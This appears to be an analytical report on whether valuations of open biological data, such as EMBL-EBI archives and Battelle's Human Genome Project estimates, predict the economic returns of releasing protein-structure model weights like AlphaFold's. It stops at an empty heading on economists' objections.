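# Do the measured returns of open biological data predict the returns of open model weights?

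## What is released, and how its returns are measured

Open data archives are public collections of biological records, such as DNA sequences and measured protein structures, that anyone may use free of charge. Economists and consultants have estimated what society gained from several of these archives and from the Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced human DNA and published the results. People who favour open AI sometimes extend these estimates to trained biological models, reasoning that because free data repaid its cost, free model weights should too. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them, along with the model's code and suitable hardware, can run the model.

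A research funder might have to apply this reasoning to a practical decision. It has supported a free protein database for years, and an economic study estimated that the database repaid its cost many times over. A laboratory funded from the same budget has now trained a model that predicts protein shapes. The laboratory could post the weights for download, or keep them and let biologists use the model through a website. How much should the database study count in favour of posting the weights?

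Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and their order is the protein's sequence, which biologists write as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, the protein's structure, which largely determines what the protein can do, including which other molecules it binds and so which drugs might block it. Reading a sequence is cheap, but measuring a structure can take months or years of laboratory work, so researchers want models that predict the structure from the sequence.

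### Five things a developer can release

Writers on AI usually rank releases from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed through hosted and downloadable systems to fully open ones. It has no separate level for a published collection of a model's predictions, which people can use without running the model. A comparison with biological archives needs a different list: measured data, predictions computed in advance, weights, code, and hosted access. What a user can do with any of these depends on more than permission. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a component's availability from access to it, which also requires money and hardware, technical skill or a good interface, and a component that suits the user's purpose.

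To look up a sequence, compare it with others or check a published result, a user of open biological data needs only an internet connection and enough biology to pick the right record and judge its quality. Someone with far more computing power can train a model on the same records. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its structure-prediction model, partly on data from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), according to Frontier Economics' *Open data* (2026), a valuation that the institute commissioned. People who use AlphaFold 2 benefit from the archive without visiting it, which economists count as secondary use.

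**Predictions computed in advance.** The developer runs the model on a large set of sequences and publishes the predicted structures in a database, such as the AlphaFold Database, that anyone with a browser can use. Frontier Economics points out that researchers then don't need the expertise or high-performance computing required to run the model. But they can look up only what someone chose to compute. A biologist who has altered a protein, or who wants to know how two proteins fit together, may find no entry.

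Downloading the weights removes that limit but requires equipment and skill. For AlphaFold 2, EMBL-EBI's training page *Predicting protein structures using the AlphaFold2 open-source code* lists a Linux machine, up to three terabytes of disk space and a modern GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The disk space is for genetic databases, which the software searches for relatives of the input sequence before it makes a prediction. The search can take tens of minutes, while the prediction itself may take seconds. The weights therefore depend on open data archives in use as well as in training. EMBL-EBI advises anyone who lacks the hardware, or cannot confidently follow the installation instructions, to use ColabFold, a version that runs through a web browser.

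In exchange, the user gets control over the inputs, the choice of protein or combination of proteins, and the model itself. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted published research on large language models by the access it required. Continuing a model's general training, compressing it and merging it with another model all require the weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset to adapt the model to a task, mostly requires them too, because developers who host their models allow only limited versions of it. Sending inputs and studying the outputs doesn't require the weights. Although protein models differ from language models in many ways, this division should hold for both because it follows from what weights are.

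Anyone can run some open-weight models, but few people can afford the hardware for others. AlphaFold 2 runs on a single GPU, whereas Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the GPUs alone for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, at $200,000 or more.

**Code.** Weights are a file of numbers that a program must apply to produce predictions. A user who has the code without the weights can study the method and reuse parts of it, but has to train the model again to get predictions, which takes data, computing power and modelling skill. Solaiman and colleagues note that outsiders largely cannot run published code if it depends on software libraries that exist only inside the developer's organisation. Google DeepMind put AlphaFold 2's code and weights in the same public repository, so biologists tend to speak of the two as one release.

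With **hosted access**, the user sends a sequence to the developer's website or programming interface and gets a prediction. This takes little more equipment than using a database, and it works for proteins for which nobody has computed a prediction before. But the user must show the sequence to the developer, can adapt the model only as far as the developer permits, and depends on the service staying up. People who run a model on their own machines keep their data private and can keep using the same version as long as they like.

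The last two routes can overlap. ColabFold exists because outside researchers could adapt AlphaFold 2's published code and weights. EMBL-EBI also mentions a project that lets academics run the model for free on the project's own machines. Some of the return on open weights may reach people who never download them, much as secondary use extends the reach of an archive.

### Four kinds of evidence

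Access to a free archive has no price, so economists can't use one to estimate the value of a record. Analysts use other measures, which differ in what they count and in their counterfactual (what would have happened without the release).

An *input-output model* traces spending through an economy. A sequencing centre buys chemicals, the chemical supplier buys glassware and pays staff, and the staff buy groceries. Each round is smaller than the one before, because some of the money goes into savings or leaves the region. If every dollar of output leads to *a* dollars of further purchases in the region, the total is

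1 + *a* + *a*² + … = 1 / (1 − *a*),

so that *a* = 0.5 gives a multiplier of 2. Real models do this with a table of purchases among hundreds of industries, and they yield estimates of output, income and jobs. Bess and Ambargis (2011), in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, a guide by two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, warn that gross output counts the same goods again each time they go into another product. Value added, which subtracts those intermediate purchases, is the safer figure.

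The counterfactual is usually left implicit, and it is odd because it assumes that the chemists, glassware and money would otherwise have stood idle. The typical mistake in using the method is to forget this assumption. Gretton (2013), in *On input-output tables*, a staff note for Australia's Productivity Commission, complains that promoters of particular industries ignore what the same resources would have produced elsewhere. Gretton suspects that their claims would add up to much more than the whole Australian economy. NLR's *Limitations of JEDI Models*, a US national laboratory's notes on its own input-output tools, likewise describes the results as gross impacts, not a cost-benefit analysis.

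Models of the type that Bess and Ambargis describe also pose a problem for scientific data, because they cover a project's effects on its suppliers but not what later users make of its results. To include a biotechnology industry that uses free sequences, an analyst must first decide how much of that industry to credit to the sequences, then enter that amount as a starting figure, which the multiplier provides no way to check.

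*User surveys* come closer to measuring the benefit itself. The analyst asks a sample of users what they would pay for a resource that is now free, or how much time it saves them. Multiplying the typical answer by the estimated number of users, then dividing by the resource's yearly cost, gives a benefit-cost ratio. The EMBL-EBI valuation works this way. Respondents have to imagine the counterfactual, in which they lose access or have to pay for it. Some cannot, and those who volunteer for a survey may value the resource more than most users do.

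The best-documented error is in estimates of willingness to pay. Across the 87 valuation studies pooled in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, people name sums about twice as large when no money changes hands. That average may not apply to a scientific database, because researchers without their own budget may name a small sum for something they could not work without, which would lower the estimate.

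*Publication and citation counts* measure how often a resource appears in the scientific literature. They cost little to collect and cover the whole world, and analysts can now search full articles as well as reference lists, as *Usage and impact of global biodata resources* does. People often mistake citations for uses. Authors also cite work to refute it, as DCC, Britain's Digital Curation Centre, observes. Counts can also be too low, because authors often name a dataset only in the methods section or the acknowledgements, where standard citation counts miss it, as NNLM, a network of American medical libraries, notes. A more serious problem for the funder is that counts don't show what would have happened without the resource. A paper that cites a database might have appeared anyway, using a different source.

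*Difference-in-differences* supplies one. The analyst compares the change over time in a group that the release affected with the change in a group that it did not:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before).

The outcome can be anything recorded both before and after the release, such as papers, patents or clinical trials. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) explains that the subtraction gives the effect of the release only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it and nobody changed their behavior in anticipation. Analysts often check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, but finding no divergence is limited evidence, because these checks often lack the statistical power to detect one.

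The calculation also fails if the release changes the comparison group. Suppose biologists publish 100 papers a year on proteins that are about to enter a database and 100 on proteins that are not. A year after the release, the figures are 140 and 100, so the estimated effect is 40 papers. But both groups might have grown to 120 without the release, and the database might only have shifted 20 papers from the second group to the first. In that case, the total would be 240 with or without the database, and the release would have added no research. The four figures would be the same if the release had added 40 papers. Roth and colleagues note that the standard framework assumes there are no such spillovers, so the analyst has to look for them separately.

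When an archive publishes records in batches over several years, the usual regression compares some newly released records with others that were already out. If the effects of release vary, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Econometricians have devised corrections, but *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) still describes practice beyond the simple two-group case as sometimes ad hoc.

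### Gross and incremental return

Suppose all these problems solved and the benefit of an open resource known exactly. Call it *B*(open). The gross return is that whole amount. The incremental return is what remains after subtracting the benefit of the next-best form of access:

gross return = *B*(open)

incremental return = *B*(open) − *B*(next best).

A free database's benefit-cost ratio doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from openness. For example, a hypothetical free database costs £5 million a year and yields £100 million in benefits, a ratio of 20. If a subscription version would have yielded £80 million, because the heaviest users would have paid, openness is responsible for £20 million of the benefit. If a subscription version would have yielded £10 million, openness is responsible for £90 million.

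Even a study with a good counterfactual may not measure the return relevant to the funder's decision about the model. Users who report the time they save are comparing having the archive with not having it, so their answers measure the value of having the archive at all. The model already exists, and the funder is choosing between two ways of letting people use it. Only the incremental return of one way over the other is relevant to that choice.

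### When a measured return carries over

Economists and philosophers use the term "transfer" for predicting the effect of one kind of release from the measured effect of another. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes "it works somewhere", which a good study can establish, from "it will work for us", which the person making the decision needs to know.

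Cartwright's main example is a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that reduced child malnutrition by teaching mothers about nutrition and handing out extra food. The World Bank funded a similar project in Bangladesh, which had little success, although the mothers did learn the lessons. Families there often gave the child the project's food in place of the usual meal, which then went to someone else. Men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law ran the kitchen. Cartwright attributes the success in India to putting *additional* food in the hands of an informed person who controlled the child's diet, which the Bangladeshi project often failed to do.

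Cartwright writes a policy's outcome as *Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*, where *X* is the policy and *W* stands for other causes. The strength of the policy's effect, *b*, combines all the supporting factors the policy needs to have any effect. These factors vary from place to place, so a value of *b* measured in one study may not hold elsewhere. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) therefore asks for evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in the new setting and that the supporting factors are present there. A general resemblance between the settings is no substitute for this evidence. Protein data and protein weights are both biological, digital and free, but that is very little reason to expect the returns on one to predict the returns on the other.

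Databases and model weights differ in their causal role. A database helps a biologist by making a structure quick to find. Posting weights does this only for people who can run the model or whose colleagues build a service on it. It also has effects that no database has, because users can fine-tune the model or take it apart. The measured return of a database could therefore be higher or lower than the return of weights. Cartwright stresses that carelessly transferring results leads people both to adopt policies that fail and to reject policies that would have worked.

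The supporting factors are the users and the resources they have. If most of the database's benefit came from laboratory biologists with a browser, that benefit predicts little about a release that mainly serves groups with GPUs, disk space and someone who can install the software. A funder could widen access by paying for computing time or user training, but the calculation of returns would then have to include that cost.

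For this funder, the alternatives to openness must also be comparable, because the incremental return depends on them. Without an open database, biologists might have had a subscription service, scattered private collections, or nothing. If the laboratory keeps its weights, biologists still have a website that runs the model, and perhaps a database of its predictions. A biologist who wants the structure of one ordinary protein loses almost nothing without the weights, while a group that needs to retrain the model on its own measurements may lose the whole benefit. A valuation of the database does not show how many users of each kind there are.

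## Three views on whether the evidence carries over

Writers on open models have drawn different conclusions from the record of open data and open software. Some expect released weights to repay their cost, as the archives did. Others think the archives succeeded for reasons that don't apply to weights. A third, intermediate view is that the evidence supports publishing a model's predictions and running services for biologists, but is less useful for deciding whether to release weights. Hardly any writers set out their reasoning in full, and most give only a step or two while arguing about something else, such as American competitiveness, scientific publishing or biosecurity.

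### The evidence carries over

The argument from data to weights has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Open biological data repaid its cost many times over.
2. It did so because anyone could copy it for almost nothing, and because people found uses for it that its makers had not foreseen.
3. Anyone can copy weights for almost nothing too, and people find unforeseen uses for them.
4. Therefore open weights will probably repay their cost.

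The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which supplies a cause, cheap copying followed by unplanned reuse, that could operate for both data and weights. Without that premise, the only link between them is the kind of general resemblance that Cartwright warns against.

AlphaFold is the best example of such reuse. *Building a starry sky of knowledge in the life sciences*, an article from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, lists the public data on which Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold: measured structures from the Protein Data Bank, sequences and annotations from UniProt, and metagenomic data (genetic material sampled from whole communities of microbes) from MGnify. Few of the biologists who deposited those structures over several decades can have expected them to be used to train a neural network.

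For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, Carter and Butchello (2026) interviewed people who run biological databases and models. One interviewee called biological AI tools "simply a condensed form of the data" behind them, which supports the third premise. If so, anyone who favours open data has some reason to favour open weights. But the interviewee was talking about how to govern access, and the remark is equally a reason to extend restrictions on sensitive data to the models that developers train on it. Condensing the data also loses information, so nobody can open a file of weights, find one measured structure and check which laboratory produced it.

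Structural biologists have made the case from their own experience. AlphaFold 3 extends AlphaFold 2 to small molecules and nucleic acids, but *Nature* published the paper on it in May 2024 without the model's code. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, ten researchers in all, protested in a letter to the editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They wrote that other groups had been able to extend AlphaFold 2 to design proteins and predict how proteins assemble "because the code and models were open and downloadable". They considered Google DeepMind's web server for AlphaFold 3 no substitute because it allowed ten predictions a day and could not handle new drug-like molecules. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, the developers said they would release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. Wankowicz later told Science News, for *The AI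 model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, "It's hard to evaluate a computational product without seeing the raw information."

Unlike any valuation of an archive, this testimony concerns released weights, so a funder who relies on it has to generalise only from one protein model to another. However, the signatories were mostly the sort of people who gain most from downloading weights, and the letter contains no estimate of what they would have achieved without doing so. Biologists could also often have got some of the benefits it lists, such as structure predictions for individual proteins, from the AlphaFold Database.

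### The precedent of open-source software

Outside biology, advocates of open weights usually start with the example of software. More than 200 companies and organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. The signatories recall the programmers who, in the 1980s, challenged the belief that software would advance only under tight company control. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the US military and federal research agencies depend on it. The signatories say it cut costs and also created "a shared foundation of knowledge" on which later engineers and businesses built.

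The signatories expect open weights to do the same for AI. A university or small company could adapt an advanced model without paying to train one. Competition among developers would spread to chips, cloud computing and applications, and would lower prices. Customers could keep their data on their own machines and would not depend on one supplier. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They don't think this justifies a ban, partly because defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models.

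The letter describes a mechanism and cites a precedent but does not estimate returns. It covers AI across the whole American economy and does not discuss biological models. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they would profit from the policy they recommend.

An attempt to put figures on the precedent comes from Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They acknowledge that few studies have examined the economic impact of advanced open-weight models, and write that "we can infer possible value from related research". Their reasoning comes to this:

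1. Open science and open-source software have brought large economic benefits.
2. Developers and users are taking up open-weight models quickly, much as they took up open-source software.
3. Therefore similar benefits may follow from open weights.

The conclusion is cautiously worded, as it should be. For the first premise, Özcan and colleagues say that open science initiatives added an estimated €65–95 billion a year to the EU's GDP. They also report that Blind and Schröter (2024), in an econometric study, put the long-run contribution of open-source software at about 2.2% of national GDPs. For the second premise, they report that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

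Özcan and colleagues took the first figure from the European Commission's *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), which announces a study of open-source software and hardware, not open science. According to the Commission, companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018, with a benefit to the European economy of €65–95 billion. Both economic figures in *Beyond the Binary* therefore concern software, and a funder can't learn anything from them about open scientific data.

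Dividing one sum by the other overstates the return, at €65 or more for each euro spent, because the €1 billion covers only what companies located in the EU spent in a single year. European firms also use code that people wrote earlier, in other countries or in their spare time, so the software behind the benefit must have cost more. The GitHub figure does not measure value either. It counts projects, and an open project can send queries to a closed model.

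Software is in some ways a better guide to weights than data is. Like a set of weights, a program does nothing until someone with suitable equipment runs it, and much of its value comes from people who alter it. The two are less alike when something needs fixing. A programmer can find a fault by reading open-source code and send a correction back to the shared project, which benefits every later user. Nobody can read weights in that way, and a group that fine-tunes a model normally ends up with a separate model of its own. One forecast in the Commission's announcement is that 10% more contributions to open-source code would add 0.4–0.6% to the EU's GDP each year. That forecast depends on contributions to shared projects, which have no close equivalent when only weights are released.

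Releasing more than a model's weights is closer to open science and open-source software than releasing the weights alone. *Who gets to understand AI*, a statement by the American non-profit laboratory Ai2, distinguishes open weights, which let others use and adapt a model, from Ai2's own "fully open" releases, which also include the training data, code, methods and intermediate versions. Ai2 writes of its approach, "This is what open science looks like in AI." Someone who accepts the precedent of open science or open-source software therefore has a stronger argument for publishing everything than for publishing only the weights.

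*Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, from the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, also uses the software precedent and asks policymakers to weigh risks against the "demonstrated benefits" of open source. It also cites a more direct figure, an estimate that proprietary models cost six times as much as open ones on average and that a shift of demand to open models could have saved businesses and consumers $24.8 billion in 2025. That possible saving is for customers who pay to use general-purpose models, so it has little bearing on a protein model that academic biologists could use on a website or download for free.

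Özcan and colleagues accept the inference about benefits but still want developers to withhold model weights unless the developers can show that the models are safe. They propose tiers, with open release for most models and checks on users for the most capable ones.

### The evidence does not carry over

On this view a protein database is valuable because of the work that people do on it, most of which stops when a developer posts a file of weights:

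1. Archives earned their returns through curation, common standards, permanence and ease of use.
2. Weights require hardware and skill, better models soon supersede them, and the developer can neither correct nor withdraw the copies that others hold.
3. Therefore the returns on archives are no guide to the returns on weights.

Poveda, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *The missing link in FAIR data policy*, make the fullest case for the first premise. "FAIR" stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, the standard that many funders now set for research data. They complain that funders require scientists to share data but neglect the institutions that make shared data usable. Staff at an archive give each record a permanent identifier, enforce common file formats and reject incomplete submissions. At the more elaborate collections, expert curators also read the literature,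 reconcile conflicting results and link each gene or protein to information about it in other databases. Poveda and colleagues say that this work costs a small fraction of the cost of generating the data and "increases data value many-fold".

Their example is the coronavirus pandemic. When scientists published the first genome of SARS-CoV-2 in January 2020, others could interpret it quickly because curators had spent years assembling knowledge of related viruses. Within days, researchers used public structural data to model the spike protein, the part of the virus that mattered most for vaccines. The genome was a single free file, and researchers would have learned much less from it alone.

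The human genome needs the same attention. According to UKRI, biologists' knowledge of it comes from thousands of separate experiments, and EMBL-EBI's Ensembl service combines them into one view that it updates as results come in. In 2023, UKRI awarded EMBL-EBI £80.7 million over six years to renew its technical infrastructure.

Like the advocates of open weights, Poveda and colleagues cite AlphaFold, but they use it to show the value of expensive curation rather than cheap copying. AlphaFold's developers did not have to search through scattered laboratory reports, because the Protein Data Bank and UniProt had already put structures and sequences into consistent, machine-readable form. Both curation and copying were probably necessary. If so, an advocate of open weights cannot credit the whole return to openness, and needs to ask who would do the equivalent of curation for a model.

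EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) said in 2025 that ways of sharing biological models are still developing, and that researchers who share a model at all tend to use general-purpose sites. The institute has begun a pilot repository, BioAIrepo, where scientists describe what a model does and link to the data behind it. In September 2025 it held a small set of models. Farrell, Attafi and colleagues (2026) say in *Open and sustainable AI* that poor reusability and reproducibility are eroding trust in the results of AI in the life sciences.

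Carter and Butchello write that the "openness" of a model "is not the same as 'accessibility' to users", a distinction Solaiman and colleagues also make. People may lack the hardware or skill to use a published model, and a hosted service can reach more of them by removing both obstacles. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees gave the example of Galaxy Hub, a site that offers ready-made tools for analysing biological data.

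The obstacle is more serious for some models than for others. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) says that biological design tools, which include models that design proteins, need less computing power to train than large language models and are often open-source. A model that needs little computing power to train usually needs little to run. Many university departments could provide the equipment to run AlphaFold 2. Skill may be scarcer than equipment, although a group that has installed a model can run it for its colleagues.

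One argument against carrying the evidence over, which has no obvious author, is that weights are soon superseded. A data archive keeps growing, and a structure measured thirty years ago remains useful alongside this week's. A model's weights stay as they were when training ended, and most of its users may move to a better model within a few years. If they do, an analyst who projected this year's benefit over the twenty-year life of a database would overestimate the return. However, researchers need the old version of a model to reproduce old results, and later models often reuse its methods. How fast the benefit declines is an empirical question, and the decline may be slow for a model that does one task well enough.

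It is better established that nobody can recall released weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, points out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Corrections are also harder to spread, because a developer that finds a flaw in released weights can publish a new version, but people who hold the old one need not switch, whereas everyone who visits an archive after it corrects a record sees the correction. Tse and colleagues are writing about the most capable general-purpose models, but the same holds for any file that people have downloaded.

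Yet irreversibility doesn't by itself reduce the benefit of a release. It helps honest users, since no company can take the model away from them. It counts against release only if someone might use the weights to do harm, or if the weights contain a serious error. The argument from irreversibility is therefore about harm, and does little to show that the economic returns will be low.

More generally, this view compares a well-kept archive with a neglected model, but raw data that nobody curates also earns little. If archives owe their returns to maintenance, a funder could reasonably conclude that it should pay to maintain models too, through documentation, testing, user training and permanent hosting, as BioAIrepo begins to do. And if the valuations of data are "no guide" to the returns of weights, they give no reason to expect that weights will return less than data did.

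None of these writers draws the full conclusion. Poveda and colleagues ask funders to reserve about 1% of research budgets for archives, including some that their own institutions run, and they do not object to open weights. Carter and Butchello base their argument on biosecurity and would openly release any tool with a very low potential for misuse. Their example is a model, trained on protein sequences and structures, that scores whether a protein will interact with other molecules. By that standard, they might not object to posting the weights of an ordinary structure-prediction model.

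### The evidence carries over in part

A funder could accept much of both cases by separating the things that a developer can release. Nobody seems to defend this position as a whole, but the argument for it is easy to construct:

1. Most of the measured benefit of open biological data went to people who looked things up in a maintained collection.
2. A database of predicted structures benefits them in the same way, and a hosted model comes close, because neither requires them to run anything.
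3. Weights bring benefits mainly through the smaller number of people who can run or alter a model.
4. Therefore the measured returns are good evidence for publishing predictions and maintaining services, and weaker evidence for releasing weights.

The developers of AlphaFold have provided the best support for the second premise. They published the AlphaFold Database with EMBL-EBI in 2021, and in the anniversary article *AlphaFold*, Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) call its release "a tipping point" in the system's worldwide adoption. They report that more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the database, including more than a million in low- and middle-income countries. Few of those users can have had the equipment and training to install AlphaFold 2.

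According to the same article, the AlphaFold Server, through which non-commercial users can run AlphaFold 3, has made more than 8 million predictions for "thousands of researchers", far fewer users than the database has. The server is newer and does a more specialised job, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that evidence about a database may not apply even to a website that runs the model.

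User counts are also a poor measure of value. A biologist who checks one structure and a group that builds a new design method from the weights each count as one user, though the group's method may help thousands of others. ColabFold depends on released weights, so an analyst who credits all of its users' benefit to "services" will underestimate what the weights contributed.

The first premise has a similar weakness. Few people download a whole archive to train a model, but AlphaFold came from that kind of use. If such bulk reuse produces a large part of an archive's value, the people who matter most to its returns resemble those who download weights, and the third premise is much weaker.

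Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that a platform for hosting biological models would be expensive, because computing, software maintenance and user support must be paid for as long as it runs. Posting weights costs the developer little, because users pay for their own computing. A hosted service may therefore bring a larger gross benefit than downloadable weights and still give the funder a worse return. Some interviewees also doubted that scientists abroad would trust a platform run by the US government.

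Some funders have already chosen managed access. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, plans to sort the data and AI tools in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine by how easily someone could misuse them, and to check users of the riskier ones more strictly. CEPI gives security as its reason, so its choice isn't evidence of what it thinks about economic returns. This view also doesn't require a funder to choose one form of release. Google DeepMind published both the predictions and the weights for AlphaFold 2. The view matters most to a funder that can afford to release only one of them, or that has reasons to withhold the weights.

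### Where the views part

The three views disagree on five points.

The choice between the three views depends first on what the headline figures measure. All three assume that open biological data repaid its cost, but the first also assumes that openness itself produced the returns, not just the existence of the data or the spending on it. If the figures for the Human Genome Project and EMBL-EBI are mostly gross returns, less of the evidence carries over to open weights, however closely weights resemble data.

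People also disagree about whether AlphaFold's influence came from the database or the model. Hassabis and colleagues credit the database for AlphaFold's worldwide adoption, while Wankowicz and colleagues credit the open code and models for the research that followed. Both could be right about different groups of scientists. But if most of the gain came from the database, a funder who treats AlphaFold as a success for open weights will expect too much from the next release of weights.

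The third disagreement is about how much people will use released models. Advocates of open weights expect many people to adapt them and build tools for others. Sceptics expect most biologists to lack the means to do this, and many models to sit unused. Use may differ between a large language model and a small protein model, and between a model's first year and its fifth.

The fourth concerns the alternative to openness, because the incremental return on open weights is smaller when the alternative is better. For Wankowicz and colleagues, the alternative was a server with a daily limit and no way to test new drug-like molecules. Carter and Butchello have in mind a better one, a hosted service that gives vetted researchers what they need and in some cases lets them fine-tune the model.

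Finally, studies of economic returns usually leave out harm. Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open weights but say these "do not by themselves determine" whether a developer should release a particular model. Jaime Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI's biology programme, would apply managed access "in a targeted way to the most powerful models". Tse and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) for the claim that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. In the report, this claim covers only models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and even for those it depends on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

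## The Human Genome Project: economic output and the effect of open sequence

The best-known figure for the return on open biological data is 141 to 1. It comes from Battelle (2011), an Ohio research organisation that estimated the Human Genome Project's effect on the American economy. US federal agencies spent $3.8 billion on the project between 1988 and 2003, or $5.6 billion in 2010 prices. Battelle linked the project to $796 billion of output from 1988 to 2010 and divided that by the spending in 2010 prices. *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers* (Levitan, 2015), published on a fact-checking site, reported that President Obama was still repeating the result in January 2015, rounded to $140 for every dollar spent.

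The ratio is very weak evidence for openness. The project's scientists gave the sequence away as they produced it, but the calculation doesn't depend on who could read the sequence. A much less famous study, of genes that a private company sequenced first, comes closer to measuring what openness added.

### From industry sales to $796 billion

Battelle used IMPLAN, a commercial input-output model that covers more than 420 American industries, and applied it to three streams of activity.

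| Starting activity | Direct output | Total output | Share of grand total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on the project, 1988–2003 | $5.6bn | $16.8bn | 2% |
| Later federal genomics research, 2004–2010 | $7.2bn | $21.5bn | 3% |
| Genomics industry, 1993–2010 | $252.0bn | $757.9bn | 95% |
| All three | $264.8bn | $796.3bn | 100% |

For each dollar the project spent, the model adds 67 cents of output among suppliers and $1.31 from the household spending of researchers and suppliers' staff. Including the original dollar, the multiplier is 2.98, which under the formula given earlier means that people spend about 66 cents of every dollar again. Later federal research has the same multiplier because Battelle entered both kinds of spending under "Scientific R&D services". Any other research grant entered there would also get 2.98, whatever the scientists discovered and whether or not they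 published it.

So the project's own spending yields a ratio of about 3 to 1. The rest of the 141 comes almost entirely from the industry.

Battelle measured the industry by listing firms whose main business was genomics, such as instrument makers, testing laboratories and biotechnology companies. It took their staff numbers from a database of business records, and the model converted jobs into output. Drug companies do too much besides genomics for this to work, so Battelle counted a share of their research budgets instead, rising from 3% to 20% by 2010. Battelle's notes date the 3% to 2004, but its table already has 3% in 2000 and about 8% in 2003. The 20% rests on an estimate by a Tufts University centre that personalised medicine made up between 12% and 50% of drug companies' pipelines. Battelle treats this research spending as output, though most people would call it a cost. The $9.1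 billion that it attributes to drug companies' genomics research in 2010 makes up about two-fifths of the industry's direct output that year.

Battelle in effect credited this whole industry to the Human Genome Project. The count starts in 1993, ten years before the project ended, when the listed firms already employed 15,254 people, about two-thirds of them at makers of instruments and equipment. Battelle acknowledges that some of the firms were older than the project, and says it tried to include only those whose survival, products and innovations the sequencing had "influenced". That is weak grounds for crediting the project with a firm's whole genomics business. The main evidence for a stronger link comes from interviews in which Battelle asked leading figures in the field where sequencing technology would be without the project. One replied, "The industry would not exist." These interviews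 do address the counterfactual, but the interviewees worked in a field the project had funded, and they gave no numbers.

In a summary for the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which helped to run the project, Gitlin, a policy analyst there, calculated from Battelle's figures that the project produced one job-year (one person employed for one year) for each $1,000 invested. The average income per job-year was $63,700, so people other than the project's funders, mostly the industry's investors and customers, must have paid nearly all of the income that Battelle attributes to the project.

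### Why output is not net benefit

The Life Technologies Foundation paid for the 2011 study. Life Technologies sold sequencing machines and laboratory supplies, so it belonged to the industry whose growth Battelle credited to public research. United for Medical Research, a coalition that seeks larger budgets for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), supported the update, Battelle (2013), and Life Technologies also contributed. Both sponsors stood to gain from a high estimate, but Battelle published its tables, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

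The more serious problem is that the sums are of gross output, which includes the double counting that Bess and Ambargis warn about. The 2013 update also reports value added, which totals $461.7 billion, compared with $965.6 billion in gross output.

Even value added does not measure net benefit, because it includes the wages of chemists and programmers who would mostly have had other jobs. Battelle's claim about taxes has the same problem. It compares the cost of the whole project with the taxes linked to the industry in 2010, which came to about $6 billion including multiplier effects, but most of these workers would have paid tax in other jobs too.

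### The same output over different costs

Levitan points out a mismatch in the 141: the costs stop in 2003, while the benefits run to 2010. Federal agencies went on paying for genomics research in those years, and the industry drew on that work as well. In the 2013 update, Battelle extended the benefits to 2012 and gave a second ratio that includes the later spending. In 2012 prices, the project cost $5.4 billion and the research that followed it cost $9.1 billion, which makes $14.5 billion in all:

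$965.6 billion / $5.4 billion ≈ 179

$965.6 billion / $14.5 billion ≈ 67

Battelle reports these ratios as 178 to 1 and 65 to 1. It calls the $65 "additional", so it may have subtracted the dollar originally spent. Levitan gives $66 and presents it as the replacement for $141, but the update contains both ratios, so journalists could cite either. Cossins, in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy*, led with the $178.

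The lower ratio could already be calculated from the 2011 report, which lists $7.2 billion of later federal spending. Dividing $796.3 billion by the combined spending of $12.9 billion gives 62. On this basis, the return rose from 62 to 67 between the two reports. The apparent rise from 141 to 178 is larger partly because Battelle corrected its inflation figures, which lowered the estimated cost of the project.

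Other denominators are just as easy to defend, or as hard. Private firms also paid for the activity that Battelle counts. If all the direct activity in the 2013 update goes into the denominator, public and private, the sum is

$965.6 billion / $333.4 billion ≈ 2.9,

which is simply the multiplier again. In the other direction, one could divide the 2011 total by federal funding in 1988 and 1989 alone, on the grounds that nothing would have happened without a start. That funding was $142 million in 2010 prices, and the ratio would be about 5,600 to 1. Nobody has proposed this, but Battelle's method contains no rule against it. Any early and cheap step towards a large industry will appear to have an enormous return if it gets the credit for everything that came afterwards.

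### What economists objected to

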